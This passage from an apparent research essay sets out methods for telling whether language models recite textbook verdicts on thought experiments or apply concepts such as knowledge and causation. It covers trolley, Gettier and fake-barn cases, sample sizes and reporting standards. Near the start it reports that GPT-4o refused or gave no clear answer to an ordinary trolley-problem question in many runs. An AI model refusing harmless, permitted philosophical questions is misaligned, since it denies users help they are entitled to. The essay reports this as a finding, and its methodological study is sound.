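| Original | 14 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| Answer order reversed | 14 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Situation described | 100 | 0 | 0 | 71 | 43 |
| "Morally permissible?" | 99 | 0 | 92 | 53 | 9 |

With the original prompt, GPT-4o rarely said no to pulling the lever, but it refused to answer in 21% of the runs and gave no clear answer in 48%. The study attributes this to safety training, which can make a model less likely to advise someone who asks "Should I?" in a matter of life and death. This pattern disappeared when the question was about permissibility. The other three models answered yes to every version of the trolley question at least 86% of the time.

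The same prompt also produced different results on different days. On 5 March 2026, 30% of GPT-4o's answers to the trolley problem were yes. Nine days later, 14% were, although OpenAI reported the same model version both times. The study suggests that OpenAI may have changed its safety filters or other software around the model. A researcher who tested the famous wording one day and a disguised version the next week could mistake such a change for an effect of the disguise.

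Yes-or-no questions need their own control because a model may favor one of the two words. In the trolley dilemma, GPT-4o-mini answered "yes" even to a version that swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no", so its near-perfect score there may reflect a preference for the word "yes". This preference can't explain all its answers, since it mostly answered "no" in the footbridge dilemma.

Both trolley dilemmas are decades old, and every model tested was very probably trained on text about them. GPT-4o always judged it permissible to pull the lever and never judged it permissible to push the man. These are the textbook verdicts, and a model could give them either by reciting that text or by applying a concept of permissibility.

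The reasoning models' answers to the described footbridge dilemma are harder to explain as recitation of the textbook verdict. In 71% of its answers, o3-mini endorsed pushing the man, which most of the literature treats as wrong. It may have reasoned from the number of lives saved, or it may have repeated an argument learned from utilitarian philosophers. The answers alone aren't enough to tell which. o3-mini endorsed pushing much less often under the other prompts, so it is doubtful that it had a stable view of the dilemma.

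### Causes without a story

Philosophers of causation often replace stories with "neuron diagrams", in which circles stand for events and lines show which events would bring about or prevent others. Vervoort and Nikolaev (2025), in *Causes in neuron diagrams, and testing causal reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned 25 such diagrams into text and asked chatbots what caused the last event. A diagram in this form has no characters or setting by which a chatbot could recognize it.

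In one of the best-known diagrams, events C and A both happen. C brings about D, which brings about E. A would have brought about E through B, but C blocks that route. Most people would say that C caused E and that A did not. This judgment is hard to reconcile with a simple and popular account on which C causes E if E would not have happened without C. Without C, A would have brought about E anyway.

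Vervoort and Nikolaev report that advanced versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Gemini could already identify the right causes in cases that philosophers still argue about. They describe their tests as preliminary. The answers they print for GPT-4 come from a single run, though they say the results changed little when they repeated the tests over several months.

Some of the diagrams came from a 2013 reference book by L. A. Paul and Ned Hall, and others were new variations. A model might have learned the verdicts on the published diagrams from the surrounding discussion, which uses the same letters. The variations are therefore more informative, particularly where a small change to a published diagram changes what the cause is.

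The correct answer to a new variation is harder to determine. The researchers relied on their own intuitions and on a new definition of "cause", which they developed partly in response to the chatbots' answers. They say the definition matches intuition on all the diagrams they studied. But they drew on some of these diagrams to find the definition, so this agreement is not an independent check. Verdicts from people who had no part in the project would be a better check.

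Neuron diagrams also test a narrower skill than vignettes do. The text describing a diagram states every dependency between the events, while a model reading a vignette has to work out from the story who could have prevented what. A model might therefore handle the diagram correctly and still misjudge the case of Billy and the motion detector.

### Might a model's intuitions be better than people's?

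In most of these experiments, the researchers treated people's answers as the standard, or at least as the natural comparison. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* questions this and defends what it calls "non-predictive" research, which uses models' responses to thought experiments without expecting them to resemble human responses. Such research in effect treats the models' responses as better than people's for the purposes of experimental philosophy.

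The argument is that people's intuitions are unreliable because irrelevant factors influence them and because people misunderstand the concepts involved, and that models may soon be able to avoid both problems. If they do, philosophers who want to know what follows from a thought experiment would have reason to consult a model instead of surveying people.

Free will is a natural topic for testing this. Philosophers ask whether people could act freely in a deterministic universe, where the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. A participant might wrongly take this to mean that people's decisions make no difference to what they do, although decisions can still be among the causes of actions in such a universe. A participant who denies that anyone is free because of this misunderstanding isn't answering the question about determinism.

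*Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* tested models on philosophical vignettes and found that they understood the scenarios better than human participants did, especially the deterministic ones. However, the models were highly sensitive to the framing of the case and the order of the questions. The paper concludes that models are not yet a reliable source of philosophical intuitions and would need substantial technical improvements to replace people.

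So the experiment supports the argument's claim about misunderstanding but not, so far, its claim about irrelevant factors. The trolley results suggest the same, since GPT-4o's answers depended heavily on how the question was asked. Free will is in one way a better test than the trolley problem, because philosophers disagree about whether freedom is compatible with determinism. A model therefore has no single textbook verdict to repeat, although it could still repeat one side's arguments.

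Even if later models became insensitive to framing and order, their intuitions might not have improved. A model would also be stable if it recognised each case and repeated the textbook verdict. GPT-4o-mini hardly changed its ratings when researchers altered the moral sentences, although it should have. To judge better than people, a model would have to ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do, including in cases that nobody has published.

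## Which patterns of answers separate recitation from concept application?

Researchers have to compare a model's answers to several versions of a case, because one verdict rarely shows which of four explanations is correct. The model may recite the verdict it has learned for that story. It may apply a learned theory to every story it reads, such as the rule that a belief that is true only by luck isn't knowledge. It may apply the everyday concept of knowledge, which it could have learned from ordinary talk about who knows what. Or it may not understand the story, and guess or give a habitual answer.

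Following a theory still counts as applying a concept, though perhaps one that only epistemologists use. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

| Type of case | Recites the case | Follows a learned theory | Applies the everyday concept | Does not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | Textbook verdict | Textbook verdict | Usually the textbook verdict | Guess or habit |
| Disguised | Textbook verdict only if it recognises the case | Textbook verdict | Usually the textbook verdict | Guess or habit |
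| Novel variant | Unpredictable | Expected verdict | Expected verdict | Guess or habit |
| Flipped variant | Old verdict, now wrong | New verdict | New verdict | Guess or habit |
| Divergence case, famous wording | Textbook verdict | Textbook verdict | Majority verdict | Guess or habit |
| Divergence case, new wording | Unpredictable | Textbook verdict | Majority verdict | Guess or habit |

Only cases where the epistemologists' concept and the everyday one give different answers can show which concept a model applies. These cases work best in new wording, because the model then has no familiar story to recite.

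A model that doesn't understand the stories can easily be mistaken for one that recites or one that applies the concept. If it habitually answers "does not know", it will seem to get every lucky belief right and will make the same mistake on flipped variants as a model that recites. Researchers can detect this by asking about the facts of the story, such as whether there is silk in the shawl. Human participants need this check too. In a large study of judgments about knowledge, Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024, *Registered Replication Report*) found that 46% of the 9,440 people who completed the survey failed or skipped at least one of three simple comprehension questions.

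### Fake barns

The textbook verdict is that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn when façades surround him. Colaço, Buckwalter and colleagues, in *Epistemic Intuitions in Fake-Barn Thought Experiments*, gave a version of this story to people on the streets of New Brunswick, New Jersey, and in New York parks. In their version, a tornado has destroyed most of the houses in a rural area, and the townspeople have put up façades to keep tourists coming. Gerald drives through with his son and points out a cow and then a house, which happens to be real.

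Everyone read about the façades, but some people judged whether Gerald knew he saw a cow and others whether he knew he saw a house. The cow question is a good control because the story is otherwise the same. On a scale from 0 ("doesn't know") to 6 ("knows"), the average was 5.05 for the cow and 4.11 for the house before Gerald had passed any façades, and 5.19 and 4.51 after he had passed many. So the façades made people less willing to say that Gerald knew he saw a house, but the averages stayed on the "knows" side of the scale.

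People over 30 gave the house an average rating of 3.64, and people aged 30 or younger gave it 4.89. The younger group rated the house about as highly as the cow.

Hall and colleagues adapted this story and used it with two others in 19 countries and regions. In one of the two others, Darrel correctly identifies a squirrel in a place full of nearly identical animals of another species. In the second, Emma picks the one real diamond from a display of fakes. Each story had a version without lookalikes and a version in which the person mistakes a lookalike for the real thing. The table gives the percentage of answers that attributed knowledge.

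| Story | No lookalikes | Real thing among lookalikes | Mistaken belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darrel's squirrel | 71 | 60 | 23 |
| Gerald's house | 63 | 50 | 20 |
| Emma's diamond | 35 | 18 | 10 |
| All three | 57 | 43 | 18 |

The analysis covered 4,826 people (the abstract gives 4,724). Lookalikes reduced attributions of knowledge in all three stories, as the textbook view predicts. The abstract describes people as "1.86 times more likely" to attribute knowledge without lookalikes, but 1.86 is an odds ratio (95% interval 1.78 to 1.94). The percentage of people who attributed knowledge was only about 1.3 times as high without lookalikes. Hall and colleagues call the effect small.

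Ordinary speakers in this study were evenly split about fake barns, which complicates the idea that they simply disagree with the textbook. Turri's figure of 83% for a similar story may be higher because people had to choose among four answers that combined knowing with telling.

The drop caused by the lookalikes varies less than the overall level. It was 13 percentage points for Gerald's house and 11 in Turri's experiment, where 94% chose the same answer when the other barns were real but cheap. A model that says "knows" in 98% of stories without façades and 3% of stories with them therefore treats façades very differently from the way people do. A model that goes from 60% to 48% is closer to people, even though both models would deny that Henry knows in most stories with façades.

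### Ordinary Gettier cases and a stolen coin

Most people agree with the textbook answer, that the person in the story lacks knowledge, on at least some ordinary Gettier cases. Turri reports that in follow-up studies of a story about car ownership, only around 20% of participants attributed knowledge, and that an earlier finding of a difference between people of Western and Asian backgrounds did not hold up.

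*The Gettier Intuition from South America to Asia* (Machery, Stich and colleagues, 2017) uses a story about a man, Paul, whose wife Mary has not come home. He telephones a hospital and learns that a Mary Jones has been admitted after a car crash. That patient is another woman, but Paul's wife is in a different hospital after a heart attack. Earlier work had found that people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States tended to say that the person in this kind of case lacks knowledge.

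The textbook and most speakers agree on such cases, so they are useful for detecting recitation but can't show whether a model has the everyday concept. A better test of that is a story Turri describes from an experiment by the psychologists Starmans and Friedman. Corey puts a coin in his piggy bank after reading the date on it as 1936. While he naps, his roommate takes the coin, but unknown to Corey, another coin from 1936 is already in the bank. Does Corey know that there is a 1936 coin in the bank?

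People tended to say that he knows if the stolen coin really was from 1936, but not if it was from 1938 and part of the date had rubbed off. Some philosophers would count both versions as Gettier cases, since the other coin makes the belief true in each. A model that denies knowledge in both versions follows these philosophers' classification, while one that distinguishes them is closer to ordinary speakers. The human results are not entirely settled. According to Hall and colleagues, a later study found people less willing to attribute knowledge after a replacement of this kind than in a plain case of knowledge.

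### Gödel and the liquid on Twin Earth

When Machery, Mallon and colleagues gave the Gödel story to students in 2004, slightly over half of the answers from American students agreed with Kripke, and about a third of those from students in Hong Kong did. The answers therefore varied within each group as well as between them. Some later replications found a similar difference and others did not. Critics have argued that the question is ambiguous, because it could be about whom John has in mind or whom the name refers to.

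A researcher who uses this story as a divergence case therefore has to specify whose verdict the model's answer should differ from. If a model's answer in every run is that John is talking about the man who took the manuscript, it matches the verdict of nearly all philosophers but not the responses of either group of students.

Twin Earth is a divergence case for another reason. In four experiments published in 2020, Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe found that people tend to think the liquid on the distant planet is water in one sense but not in another. A yes-or-no question can't record both judgments, and the Warsaw questionnaire may have the same limitation, because students had to choose one answer.

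A researcher can test a model for the double verdict by asking it to rate two statements separately: that there is a sense in which the liquid is water, and that there is a sense in which it isn't. A model that has learned only Putnam's verdict should reject the first statement. The same pair of statements works for Tom's pans, which don't involve a famous liquid that the model could recall from its training data.

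### What agreement with the textbook shows

If a model agrees with the textbook where ordinary speakers do not, the obvious explanation is that it learned the verdict or the theory from philosophers. Turri suspects that philosophers themselves immediately judge that the driver among the fake barns knows he is looking at a barn, but have learned to say the opposite. Even specialists in epistemology, when surveyed, tended to attribute knowledge in cases of this kind. If denying knowledge is more common in the published literature than in people's spontaneous judgments, a model that denies it probably learned to do so from the literature.

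But a model could also have learned the stricter usage of "know" entirely from everyday speech, since about half of the answers in the replication denied that Gerald knew. If a model following the theory denies knowledge 95% of the time, it is only about twice as likely to do so as a randomly chosen participant. Adding more stories in which someone picks the real thing from among lookalikes would help less if some ordinary speakers deny knowledge in all of them. Hall and colleagues couldn't check this, because each participant saw only one such story.

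A model may also be reluctant to credit anyone with knowledge. In the case of Emma's diamond, 18% of people said that she knew when there were fakes in the display, but only 35% said so when there were none, perhaps because people doubt that a shopper can recognise a diamond. If a model denies that Emma knows, it may be for this reason rather than because of the fakes, so the researcher also needs its answer to the version without them.

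Careful thought could have the same kind of effect as philosophical training. In the study of Paul and the hospital, people who solved all three puzzles in a test of reflective thinking had about twice the odds of denying knowledge as people who solved none. Reflection might also lead a model to the textbook verdict, particularly a model that reasons before it answers.

Agreement with ordinary speakers is not conclusive either. Colaço and colleagues published their results in 2014, so a model that answers that Gerald knows may have been trained on reports that people say so. The safest evidence comes from a divergence case in a new setting, paired with a control that keeps the same facts but on which the textbook and the public agree. If a model gives the textbook answer on new versions of the barns, the piggy bank and the pans, but readily attributes knowledge or applies the word "copper"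 in the controls, it has very probably learned philosophical doctrine.

### Separating the wording from the structure

A model may be partly reciting and partly judging the case. To measure how much each contributes, a researcher can give the model each story in its famous wording and in a plain new wording, each with and without the lucky accident. The following rates of "does not know" are invented.

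| | With luck | Without luck | Effect of luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famous wording | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.27 |
| Plain wording | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Effect of famous wording | 0.32 | 0.60 | |

Adding the luck raises the rate of denial by 0.27 in the famous wording and by 0.55 in the plain one, so the average effect of structure is (0.27 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.41. The famous wording raises the rate by 0.32 when there is luck and by 0.60 when there isn't, so its average effect is (0.32 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.46. Both structure and wording clearly affect the answers. A model that only recited would show no effect of luck in the famous wording, and one that only applied the concept would show no effect of wording.

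The rate of 0.70 is the most informative figure in the table. Nobody in these stories is lucky, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when the stories are in plain words. But when they are in their famous wording, it answers that the character lacks knowledge in 70% of them. If the test had included only the stories about lucky beliefs, a researcher would have seen rates of 0.97 and 0.65 and might have concluded that the plain stories were a little harder to follow.

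Whether the famous wording makes the model less sensitive to luck depends on the scale used. Luck raises the rate of denial by 0.27 in the famous wording and by 0.55 in the plain one, but the famous wording starts at 0.70, so its rate can't rise by more than 0.30. In terms of odds, the two effects are nearly the same, since luck multiplies the odds of denial by about 14 in the famous wording and about 17 in the plain one. The researcher can safely say that wording and luck both matter, but should report the four rates themselves before claiming that one weakens the effect of the other.

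Part of the effect of wording may be unrelated to memory. In *Gettier Was Framed!*, Machery, Stich and colleagues (2018) compared the story about Paul with one about Wanda, who reads the correct time from a station clock that stopped two days earlier. They report that people, who were presumably not reciting, can give substantially different verdicts on Gettier stories that differ only in philosophically irrelevant details.

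The remedy is to show people all four kinds of story. If people's rate of denial is also 0.15 higher in the famous wording, only the remaining 0.31 of the model's 0.46 difference needs a special explanation. Researchers should exclude people who have taken a philosophy course or count them separately.

Machery and colleagues also found that people were less inclined to deny knowledge in a Gettier story if they had just read one about a justified false belief. Such order effects do not always hold up, and large replications mostly failed to find a well-known one for Truetemp. Researchers testing a model can easily avoid the problem by putting each version in a separate conversation.

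### How many stories and how many runs?

The number of stories matters more than the number of times a model answers each one. Stories differ, and asking about the coin story a thousand times gives a very precise result about the coin story. Say that the effect of luck varies between stories with a standard deviation of 0.30. With n stories and k runs of each version, the 95% margin of error for the average effect is roughly

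1.96 × √((0.30² + 0.14/k) / n).

The 0.14 is the chance variation in yes-or-no answers. It is a quarter of the sum of p(1 − p) over the four rates in the table, because the average effect is half the sum of two differences.

With 10 stories and 10 runs of each version, the margin is about 0.20. Increasing the runs to 100 reduces it only to 0.19. With 40 stories and 10 runs it is 0.10, which takes 40 × 4 × 10 = 1,600 answers. With 40 stories and a single run it is 0.15, still smaller than with 10 stories and 100 runs. So 40 stories and about 10 runs is a reasonable target, though a researcher should replace the 0.30 with an estimate from a small trial.

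There may not be forty famous Gettier stories. With a dozen, the margin would be about 0.18, which is small enough to show that effects of 0.41 and 0.46 are both real, but too large to show that the wording matters more than the luck. Adding retellings of the coin story would not make up the shortfall, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the rest. Results for each famous story are still worth reporting, since the model may recite on some and not on others.

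Repeated runs add little information if the researcher sets the model always to choose its most probable next word, because the answers will be nearly identical. Varying a detail that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the order of the two options, makes the runs more informative.

A test that is too small can also miss recitation. The original study of Darrel and the squirrel had 135 participants and found no significant difference between the versions with and without lookalikes. Its estimated odds ratio was 2.00, but the interval ran from 0.77 to 5.21. The replication's overall estimate was similar, at 1.86, and its much larger sample made the difference clear. If a researcher finds no significant difference between the famous and the plain wording, that result is informative only if the interval is narrow.

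### Changing one ingredient by degrees

A researcher can also change an ingredient gradually, rather than completely as in flipped variants. Goldman's question about façades in Sweden suggests a good series. The fakes could be in the same field as the real barn, in the next village, in the next county or in Sweden, with the rest of the story unchanged.

A model that recites should deny that Henry knows he is seeing a barn whenever the story mentions papier-mâché barns, even if they are all in Sweden. A model that follows the theory of relevant alternatives should deny it when the fakes are close and change its answer at some point as they get farther away. A model that shares the most common everyday view should say that he knows in every version, though perhaps a little less often when the fakes are close. Repeating these versions with fake post boxes would show whether a change of answer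 depends on the famous setting.

Whether answers change smoothly or suddenly is not a reliable sign of understanding or recitation. Hall and colleagues let most of their participants answer on a sliding scale from 0 to 100, and the answers clustered near the two ends. When an average falls gradually from 90% to 10%, each person may switch answers abruptly but at a different point. A single model that jumps from "knows" to "does not know" between the next village and the next county could be behaving just as one person would.

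Some details of a thought experiment should make no difference to the answer. Colaço and colleagues expected that people might be less willing to attribute knowledge to Gerald if he had already passed many façades, but they found no significant effect, and average willingness was slightly higher. With only about forty people in each group, they could have missed a small effect. A researcher who expects a model to respond to a graded change should therefore first check that people do.

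### The same case in other languages

A researcher can translate a famous case into a language in which philosophers have written little about it. If the model denies knowledge in the English coin story without luck but attributes it in the translation, and does equally well on plain stories in both languages, English writing about the case has probably influenced its answers. Consistent answers are much less informative, because a model that applies the concept should give them, but so may one that has learned to connect the ten coins with "does not know" and carries that connection over into the other language.

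Verdicts also need not be exactly the same in every language. Machery and colleagues tested the hospital story at 24 sites in 17 languages. The odds of denying that Paul knew were 3.7 times as high among participants in the United Kingdom as in France, and 4.5 times as high in Brazil, while participants in Italy, Iran and Lebanon did not differ significantly from the French. How much of this variation comes from language is unclear, because only some of the samples were students and participants took the survey in different ways.

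The verb "know" can cause differences in answers. Machery and colleagues point out that it sometimes means little more than "feel certain", so a person who says that Paul knew may mean only that he had no doubt. They therefore added a question that offered a choice between saying that he knew and saying that he only thought he knew. A translated probe needs a similar choice, written by a native speaker.

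### Reasons, and what follows from a verdict

If a model's reasons mention facts that aren't in the prompt, that suggests recitation. Reasons that fit the prompt are weaker evidence that the model is applying the concept, because it can recite reasons too. Gettier's readers have explained many times that Smith's belief was true only by luck, and the same explanation would fit almost any Gettier-style story.

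One can test a model's stated reason by changing the details of the case. If a model says that Ines doesn't know because the letter was about another customer's threads, its verdict should change when the letter is about her own, and stay the same when the clerk has a different name. If the verdict doesn't change with the fact the model cited, that fact probably didn't produce the verdict.

A model can also be asked what the person in the story should do. Turri argues that people should assert something only if they know it, and that ordinary speakers largely agree. Some philosophers say that Henry, the driver among the fake barns, does not know that he is looking at a barn, yet see nothing wrong with his telling his son that it is one. In Turri's view, this shows that they do think he knows. A model could be asked, in separate conversations, whether Henry knows that it is a barn and whether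 he should say so. If it denies that he knows but approves of his saying it, the denial may be a learned phrase with little connection to how the model treats knowledge elsewhere. This is only suggestive, since some philosophers reject Turri's rule and a model may have learned their arguments too.

### Tracing memorised words in written reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can examine the reasoning word by word. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this called STIM and applied it to OLMo 2, whose training data they could search with infini-gram.

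For a given token in the model's reasoning, STIM takes the 20 tokens to which the model assigned the highest probability and looks up how often each follows the preceding words in the training data. The "local" memorisation score is high if the more probable tokens are also the ones that follow those words more often. Two further scores use the same comparison, but count how often each token appears together with influential words from the prompt or from the model's earlier reasoning. All three scores are rank correlations, so 1 means that ranking the tokens by probability and by frequency gives the same order.

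In one example, the model had to count how often the word "pitanga" occurred in a list. The right answer was six, but the model wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81 and the score for the prompt was 0.03, so the model seems to have written a common phrase instead of counting. Across the arithmetic, counting and book-title capitalisation tasks, the local score was the highest of the three scores for up to 67% of the wrong tokens.

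Nobody appears to have tried this on verdicts about philosophical cases. If someone did, the candidates after "Smith does" would include "not" and "know". The score for the prompt would show whether the model is more likely to produce words that often occur near "coins" and "Jones". The local score would be of little use because "does not know" is common in any kind of text.

A high score on the original coin story would be weak evidence of concept application, because the memorised verdict is also correct there. The researcher would have to use a flipped variant, in which the answer "not" is wrong, and compare it with the same story in plain words. Even then, the scores are correlations, so they can show that the model's preferences match what is common in its training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without those texts. Li and colleagues also knew of only two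 families of models, OLMo and Pythia, whose training data was open and indexed as the method requires.

In their results, OLMo 2 capitalised 87.5% of ordinary book titles correctly when it answered directly, but only 26.7% when it reasoned step by step. It could apparently recall well-known titles whole, but made mistakes when it went through them word by word. A model's written reasoning may therefore not describe how it reaches the same kind of answer directly. Researchers should record verdicts both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and should not use that reasoning to explain the direct verdicts.

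### What a report of a concept probe should state

Readers can only judge which explanation fits a model's answers if they know what the model saw and what the researcher expected. A report should include:

- the exact model version, the dates of the tests, the settings and any system instructions, and whether the model reasoned before answering
- the full text of every story and question, including the order of the answers and whether each story had its own conversation
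- the expected verdict for each version and its basis, whether a proof, a textbook or a survey, with the percentages and a description of the people surveyed
- what the researcher knows about exposure, such as when each story first appeared, whether the model can complete or identify it, and who or what wrote any new versions
- the number of stories and of runs, the results for every version of every story, and margins of error that treat the story as the unit
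- how many answers were refusals, unclear or based on a misunderstanding, and what the researcher did with them
- the model's explanations, or a sample chosen at random, with the rules for classifying them

If the new stories have to stay private, the researcher can publish a few of them with the template and let another team inspect the rest.

It also helps to write down in advance which pattern of answers would count as recitation, which as following a theory and which as applying the everyday concept, because almost any set of answers can be made to fit one of them afterwards. Hall and colleagues registered their plan before collecting data. When the answers on the sliding scale clustered at the ends, they changed the analysis, reported the change, and checked that the original kind of analysis gave the same pattern. A researcher who finds partway through a study that a model recognises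 half of the disguised stories could do the same.
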